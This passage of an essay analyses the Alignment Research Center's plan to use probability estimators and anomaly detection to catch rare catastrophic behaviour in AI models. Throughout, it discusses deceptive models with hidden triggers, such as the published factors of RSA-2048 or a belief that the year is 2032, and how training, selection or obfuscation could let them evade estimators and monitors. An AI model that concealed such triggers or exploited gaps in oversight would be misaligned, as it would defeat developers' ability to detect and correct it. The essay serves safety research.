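These limits apply to functions that a network has to learn from examples, not to what its weights can contain. A network can compute AES with a fixed secret key, because AES is a circuit and a network can imitate its gates. Someone who knows the key can write suitable weights directly, but ordinary training on examples of encrypted blocks should never find them if AES is secure. A backdoor inserted by editing a network's weights is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does.

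The boundary is less clear when the training data include more than inputs and outputs. Noam Wies and colleagues proved in 2022 that some parity problems become learnable when the examples also show intermediate results. A language model's training data can likewise include a published description of a cipher, or a key that someone left in a document. Training can then put a cryptographic function into the network, but anyone with the training data has the same helpful information, and a parallel search for explanations could use it too. A capable model that deliberately conceals its own computations would be a different case.

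The limits on learning show that gradient descent can't discover a function someone else has hidden well, but they also leave open whether it can explain every function it does discover, which matters more for ARC. Finding the explanation might resemble learning a parity on 100 bits even when finding the network was easy. For example, a simple test like the Fermat test can be easy to learn while the better test that exposes its errors is hard to find.

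### What would settle the question

Researchers may fail to explain a trained network because they lack good enough methods, so the failure does not show that the network's structure is cryptographically hidden. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Christiano wrote in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that success on AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. Another commenter claimed to have calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo networks exactly from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but the code was private at the time, so readers could not check the claim.

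The clearest evidence against ARC would be an ordinarily trained network with a behaviour confirmed by sampling, and a proof that any efficient explanation of that behaviour would break a trusted cryptographic assumption. The proof would have to hold even for someone with the random seed, the data and every intermediate version of the weights. No such example appears to exist. The theorem on circuits is the nearest result, but its attacker keeps a secret that would be in the record of an ordinary training run.

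Evidence in ARC's favour would have to come from many networks, since success on one could depend on a method made for that network. Researchers could train networks of increasing size on a range of tasks, run the same automatic explanation method alongside training, and compare the compute needed to explain each network with the compute needed to train it. If the ratio stayed roughly constant while the estimates matched sampling, this would strongly support the 2022 conjecture. If the ratio grew exponentially on some task for every known method, researchers could try to prove hardness for that task. Christiano has said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

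Primality testing would be a demanding test case of the same kind. Christiano asked for a program that produces a primality test that also rejects Carmichael numbers. The program would be given the Fermat test, an explanation of why primes pass it, and advice shorter than the test and explanation combined. Researchers can check any proposed solution because they already know how to distinguish Carmichael numbers from primes.

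## Whether an estimator for typical cases would serve alignment

An estimator could work on every network that researchers have tried and still fail on others. How much this matters depends on which others, because developers don't choose networks at random. An estimator that is right about 999 networks in 1,000 is little help if the developer deploys the one it gets wrong.

ARC's two proposed uses, estimating rare failures and detecting anomalies, need different things from the estimator.

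### What rare-failure estimates have to get right

To estimate how often a deployed model will do something catastrophic, developers need an estimator that works on that model, not on every possible network. But if they also use the estimates to choose between models or to guide training, the estimator has to work on every version they compare.

The estimates can be very imprecise and still be useful for alignment. The Alignment Research Center argued in 2024 that the main task is to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model almost never takes one by accident. A deceptive model would take one deliberately whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity. Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake once in 10¹² inputs, and the benign model causes a catastrophe by accident once in 10³⁰. An estimator that was wrong by a factor of a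 million in either direction would still rank them correctly. But an estimator that did not account for the deceptive reasoning would return about 10⁻³⁰ for both.

Developers also need a program that recognises catastrophic actions. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model and give it more time to examine each action. The plan can work even if this detector misses most catastrophes, as long as it has some chance of catching each one. But it fails in two cases, even with a perfect estimator. The first is when the deceptive model can identify a harmful action that the detector never recognises, because the true probability of a detected catastrophe could then be zero. The second is when harmless actions set off the detector more often than the deceptive model makes mistakes.

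### What anomaly detection has to get right

Anomaly detection checks, for each input, whether the usual explanation of the model's good behaviour still applies. The explanation only has to fit one model, but the check has to work on unusual inputs, because an attack is most likely there.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a cautious way to detect anomalies. (ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In its running example, an AI system guards a diamond that cameras monitor. Developers prepare examples in which tampering accounts for at most a small share ε of the cases where the diamond appears safe. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases might be the complete set of legitimate ones. The method flags a new case if at least one such set fails to account for it.

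Suppose ε is 1%, and three mechanisms account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the cases. The first two cover 99.9%, so the method flags anything that depends on the third. This is the right result if the third mechanism is tampering, but that mechanism may just be an uncommon way for a diamond to stay safe. ARC considers such false alarms a mild problem because developers can reduce them by making ε smaller.

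New situations cause more serious false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training examples, a system that stops a thief keeps the diamond safe for a new reason, and the method may flag this as readily as tampering. To address this, ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is really there, its presence explains both readings, whereas a thief has to tamper with each sensor separately. The method would therefore trace both readings back to their common cause.

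*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by the researcher who left ARC in 2025, examines a related test that removes part of the system's actions and checks whether the sensors start to disagree. According to the post, this test would flag a system that was guarding honestly. If a thief attacks every camera and the system defends them all, removing half of its defence leaves half of the cameras showing a false picture. The researcher expected false alarms whenever a thief used a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected them only in outlandish cases, such as a battle between swarms of tiny robots. They could not settle the disagreement because nobody had an algorithm to test.

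A broader definition of the usual reason would cause fewer false alarms, but, as Filan objected, it might also cover a model that behaves well only until it can take over.

ARC often studied a simpler problem in which an anomaly has an exact definition. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U solve the same tasks, and the detector must flag cases where U's answer differs from T's, without taking the time to run T. The former ARC researcher doubts that even this can be done. For instance, T might find chess moves by searching every possible continuation, while U relies on learned patterns. Their moves often agree, but it is hard to see which parts of U would correspond to steps in T's search.

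The experimental evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors that use a model's internal features, and they discriminated well on only some tasks. Most of these difficulties have nothing to do with cryptography. Even if an estimator were accurate on every network, someone would still have to define which reasons count as the same.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

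The argument for an estimator that handles ordinary networks is that testing can establish little about rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in 10⁹, the chance that N random tests all miss the failure is about e^(−N/10⁹), which falls to 5% when N is about 3 × 10⁹. A developer who ran that many tests without a failure could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10⁹.

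But if the rate is just under one in 10⁹, 10¹⁰ uses would still produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000. To be 95% confident that 10¹⁰ uses carry at most a 1% chance of any failure, the developer would need about 3 × 10¹² tests without a failure, or 300 times as many tests as uses. This many uses is realistic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, warn that when users query a model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur.

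An estimator could help without handling every network. In his 2025 talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton returns to the model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers may not know how to write newspaper articles that would convince it, but they can randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name. Suppose three details each have 1,000 values, and only one value of each is convincing. Then one input in 10⁹ triggers the bad behaviour. An estimator that found the three checks inside the network could multiply their probabilities, as in the earlier example of three independent conditions.

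The accuracy of this calculation is limited by the estimator's information about the inputs. In a post also called *Low Probability Estimation*, the former ARC researcher imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in 10¹² prompts, but if they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000. Over 10¹⁰ prompts, the model would probably never fail in the first case and would fail about two million times in the second.

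The correlation comes from how people write prompts, so it may not appear anywhere in the model. The researcher thinks it is reasonable to require only that the estimator have as much information as the model, but doubts that this would help with ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually doesn't represent how often users will trigger the misbehaviour.

The post also considers how often a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words, would write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". The researcher thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because so many different stories could end this way. ARC may only need to notice that the model would deliberately cause harm under certain conditions, which is a narrower task than predicting every accidental output.

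Results on wide random networks show that an estimator can beat sampling on some rare events, but nobody has shown this for the trained models that companies deploy. An estimator that did so would give developers information about ordinary models that no feasible amount of random testing could provide, even if an adversary could still design a network to defeat the estimator.

### What happens when developers choose the lowest estimate

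The case against relying on such an estimator begins with selection. Suppose one network in 1,000 conceals its risk from the estimator, and a developer trains 10,000 networks and deploys the one with the lowest estimate. About ten of the candidates conceal their risk. The chance that one of them wins depends on where their estimates fall in the ranking:

| Where the ten concealed networks rank | Chance that the winner is concealed |
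|---|---|
| Anywhere among the 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Among the lowest 100 | 10% |
| Among the lowest 20 | 50% |

The estimator is right about 99.9% of the networks in every row. The lower rows are plausible because a network whose risk the estimator can't detect will tend to look safer than one whose risk it can. The developer can reduce the danger by setting a standard in advance and choosing at random among the networks that meet it. If the 1,000 networks with the lowest estimates meet the standard, the chance of choosing one with a concealed risk is about 1%, even if all ten such networks are among them.

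A simple bound shows how reliable the estimator would have to be. If a share q of networks conceal their risk and the developer chooses among N of them by any rule, the chance of choosing a concealed one is at most N × q. Here N × q is 10, so the bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. With 10,000 candidates, the bound guarantees a chance of at most 1% only if no more than one network in a million conceals its risk.

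Training a model to lower its estimate applies much stronger selection pressure. Even choosing the better of two versions at each of 100 steps selects among up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible networks. No realistic guarantee about average networks would still be useful after its bound was multiplied by a number that large.

Training could exploit an estimator's ordinary mistakes without building anything cryptographic. Suppose a model fails when two internal conditions both hold. Each holds on one input in 1,000, and they are independent, so an estimator that assumes independence correctly returns one in a million. Training then changes the network so that each condition holds on one input in 2,000, but always at the same time as the other. The estimate falls to one in four million, while the true failure rate rises to one in 2,000, 500 times as high as before.

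This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. The former ARC researcher lists it among the main concerns about training against such estimates. Evidence about what gradient descent can learn makes accidental cryptography unlikely, but it doesn't make simpler errors like this one less likely.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center said that developers would need an "adversarially robust estimator", which is one reason it plans to monitor training. In the example above, the advice would have to include the fact that the two conditions had started to coincide. It is unknown whether a practical monitor would notice every such change.

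Developers can also bias an estimate through their choice of arguments. If they keep searching until the estimate looks acceptable, they will tend to stop at an argument that leaves out some of the risk. The Alignment Research Center lists this as a separate problem, called cherry-picking, which could arise even if nobody selected the network itself.

### A trigger that no tester can produce

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it sees the solution to a puzzle such as factoring this number. The model can check a proposed solution by multiplying the two factors, but neither the model nor its testers can find one, so searching for bad inputs during training won't reveal the bad behavior.

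An accurate probability estimate may not help either. If the inputs are random pairs of 1,024-bit numbers, the chance of drawing the two factors in either order is 2 in 2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 10⁻⁶¹⁶. The former ARC researcher argues that a training signal this weak would be "lost in the noise". The estimate is correct for random inputs but is a poor guide to the real danger, because someone may eventually factor the number and publish the result.

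But the rule itself may be easy to see. The network could contain the published number, a circuit that multiplies two numbers from the input, and a comparison whose result switches on the harmful behaviour. Someone inspecting the network could set the comparison's result to a match and see what the rest of the network does. They could then disconnect the comparison from the harmful behaviour without knowing the factors.

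An estimator could do something similar by calculating the probability of harm given that the comparison succeeds. This probability is close to 1, so training would have a strong signal. Hilton suggests that developers might describe such inputs implicitly, for example as all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, even though nobody can produce one. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes, similarly argues that we can object to a model that would kill everyone if it saw a solution to a certain logical formula, even if we can't solve the formula.

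Forcing the comparison creates a technical difficulty, which the Alignment Research Center discusses in general terms. If the estimator uses only internal states that some input produces, it may first have to find such an input. If it also uses states that no input produces, it can misjudge a model that checks its own work, because it might predict that the checks sometimes fail when in reality they always pass.

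A function that looks random doesn't always obstruct an estimator, though. In another of ARC's examples, one layer of a network computes a pseudorandom bit h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two bits agree. The output is always 1. An estimator that models each layer separately treats the bits as two independent coin tosses and returns 1/2. An estimator that detects that both layers compute the same function can treat h(x) as a single coin toss and return 1, without using any other information about h.

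If someone obfuscates the whole network, including the rule, there may no longer be a recognisable comparison to force or connection to remove. For a suitably designed trigger, the earlier argument about obfuscated circuits implies that no efficient estimator could reliably tell this network from an obfuscated one without the rule. Hiding the rule as well as the input requires much stronger assumptions and a much more elaborate network than the plain version, in which cryptography hides only the input.

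A record of how the network was made could still reveal the rule. ARC illustrates this with a model that misbehaves on any input that satisfies a particular logical formula. For a random formula like the one discussed earlier, with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the default estimate is that a random input satisfies it with probability about 10⁻⁵⁸. If the training process chose the formula so that some input satisfies it, the true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A record of that process could reveal this even if the formula alone does not.

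A capable model might not need a separate rule. It could read in the news that someone has factored RSA-2048, conclude that its opportunity has come, and act using the same general reasoning it uses for everything else. For such cases, ARC hopes to find an estimator that understands future inputs as well as the model does. The former ARC researcher objects that if the model has its own estimate of how likely the signal is, the task is to extract that estimate from its reasoning, which is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Calculating probabilities over many inputs doesn't obviously help with that problem.

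### How much generality ARC asks for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has usually aimed for explanations that work in the worst case, which would require an explanation for every possible behaviour. In 2022 ARC acknowledged that a single pathological example might interest only theorists, but considered such examples extremely valuable to its own research. In its 2024 work on rare failures, however, ARC accepted that accurate estimates for every program are infeasible and sought only estimates good enough to detect deliberate harm. The two positions are compatible if every dangerous behaviour has an explanation and developers can find it in time.

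The Alignment Research Center's 2026 list of what its plan requires is more concrete. It includes the estimators, advice and methods for real-world data discussed earlier, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the center calls the most neglected part of the plan. Anomaly detection is an optional fifth item, mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a precise conjecture.

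The list also suggests a broader use for an estimator for typical cases. A trained network's weights are very unusual compared with those of random networks, but the network may be typical of some narrower collection. For instance, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm, together with a random seed, is enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned by playing against itself. Advice could describe the narrower collection, and the estimator could then treat the network as a typical member of it.

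It would then matter less whether an estimator works on all networks or only on typical ones, but finding the right description would become the hard part. The short program for AlphaZero would take a long time to run, so ARC suggests adding longer descriptions that run faster. It says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Treating an unexplained network as a warning

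In 2022 ARC left open how to design algorithms that degrade gracefully when they fail. One possibility is an estimator that also reports when it has found no adequate explanation for a network, so that developers can treat that network as suspect instead of relying on a default guess. The estimator would have to explain nearly all harmless networks, though not every network.

Suppose again that ten out of 10,000 networks have a hidden risk, and that we flag every network the estimator fails to explain. If it fails on all ten and on 20% of the others, we flag about 2,008 networks, and only 0.5% of those are dangerous. For half of the flagged networks to be dangerous, the estimator would have to fail on no more than about 0.1% of the harmless ones. ARC can't yet explain even simple trained networks, so at present this rule would flag almost everything.

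A high rate of false alarms isn't always a problem. A developer with 10,000 cheap candidate networks could discard every flagged one and still have almost 8,000 left. But if a developer has only one very expensive model, a flag would only raise the chance of a concealed risk from 0.1% to 0.5%.

The warning also depends on a good test of whether an explanation is complete. Comparing the estimate with sampled results can expose structure that affects common behaviour, but a trigger that fires once in 10⁹ inputs would make no visible difference. Another test could measure how much of the network's description the explanation covers. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to describe, so an explanation that covered 99.99% of them would leave 1.6 million bits uncovered, enough to hold about 780 numbers the size of RSA-2048.

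Cryptography also limits the warning because any efficient alarm, like the estimates in the generator example, must respond almost identically to random targets and targets made from a hidden seed. If harmless networks often contain random-looking data, such as memorised passwords or file checksums, the developer must accept either many false alarms or many missed seeds.

The prospects are better for a network that someone has obfuscated as a whole. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes such a network hard to distinguish from other obfuscated networks with the same function, but not from ordinary trained ones. A developer could refuse to deploy any network with a large part that nobody can explain, without knowing whether that part was harmful. This policy would have few drawbacks if ordinary training rarely produced such networks, but nobody has measured how often it does.

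Developers would also have to avoid responding to a warning by retraining until it disappears, because this would select for unsafe networks that don't trigger the warning as well as for safe ones. They would need to give more weight to the cause of the warning than to whether the next version passes.

Warnings about individual inputs would need an even lower rate of false alarms. If a model receives a billion queries a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000, there will be 100,000 false alarms a day. ARC suggests that when a model acts against its developers, it may be enough to flag the input, shut the system down and retrain it on that case. This would not work if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could judge whether the flagged action was harmful.
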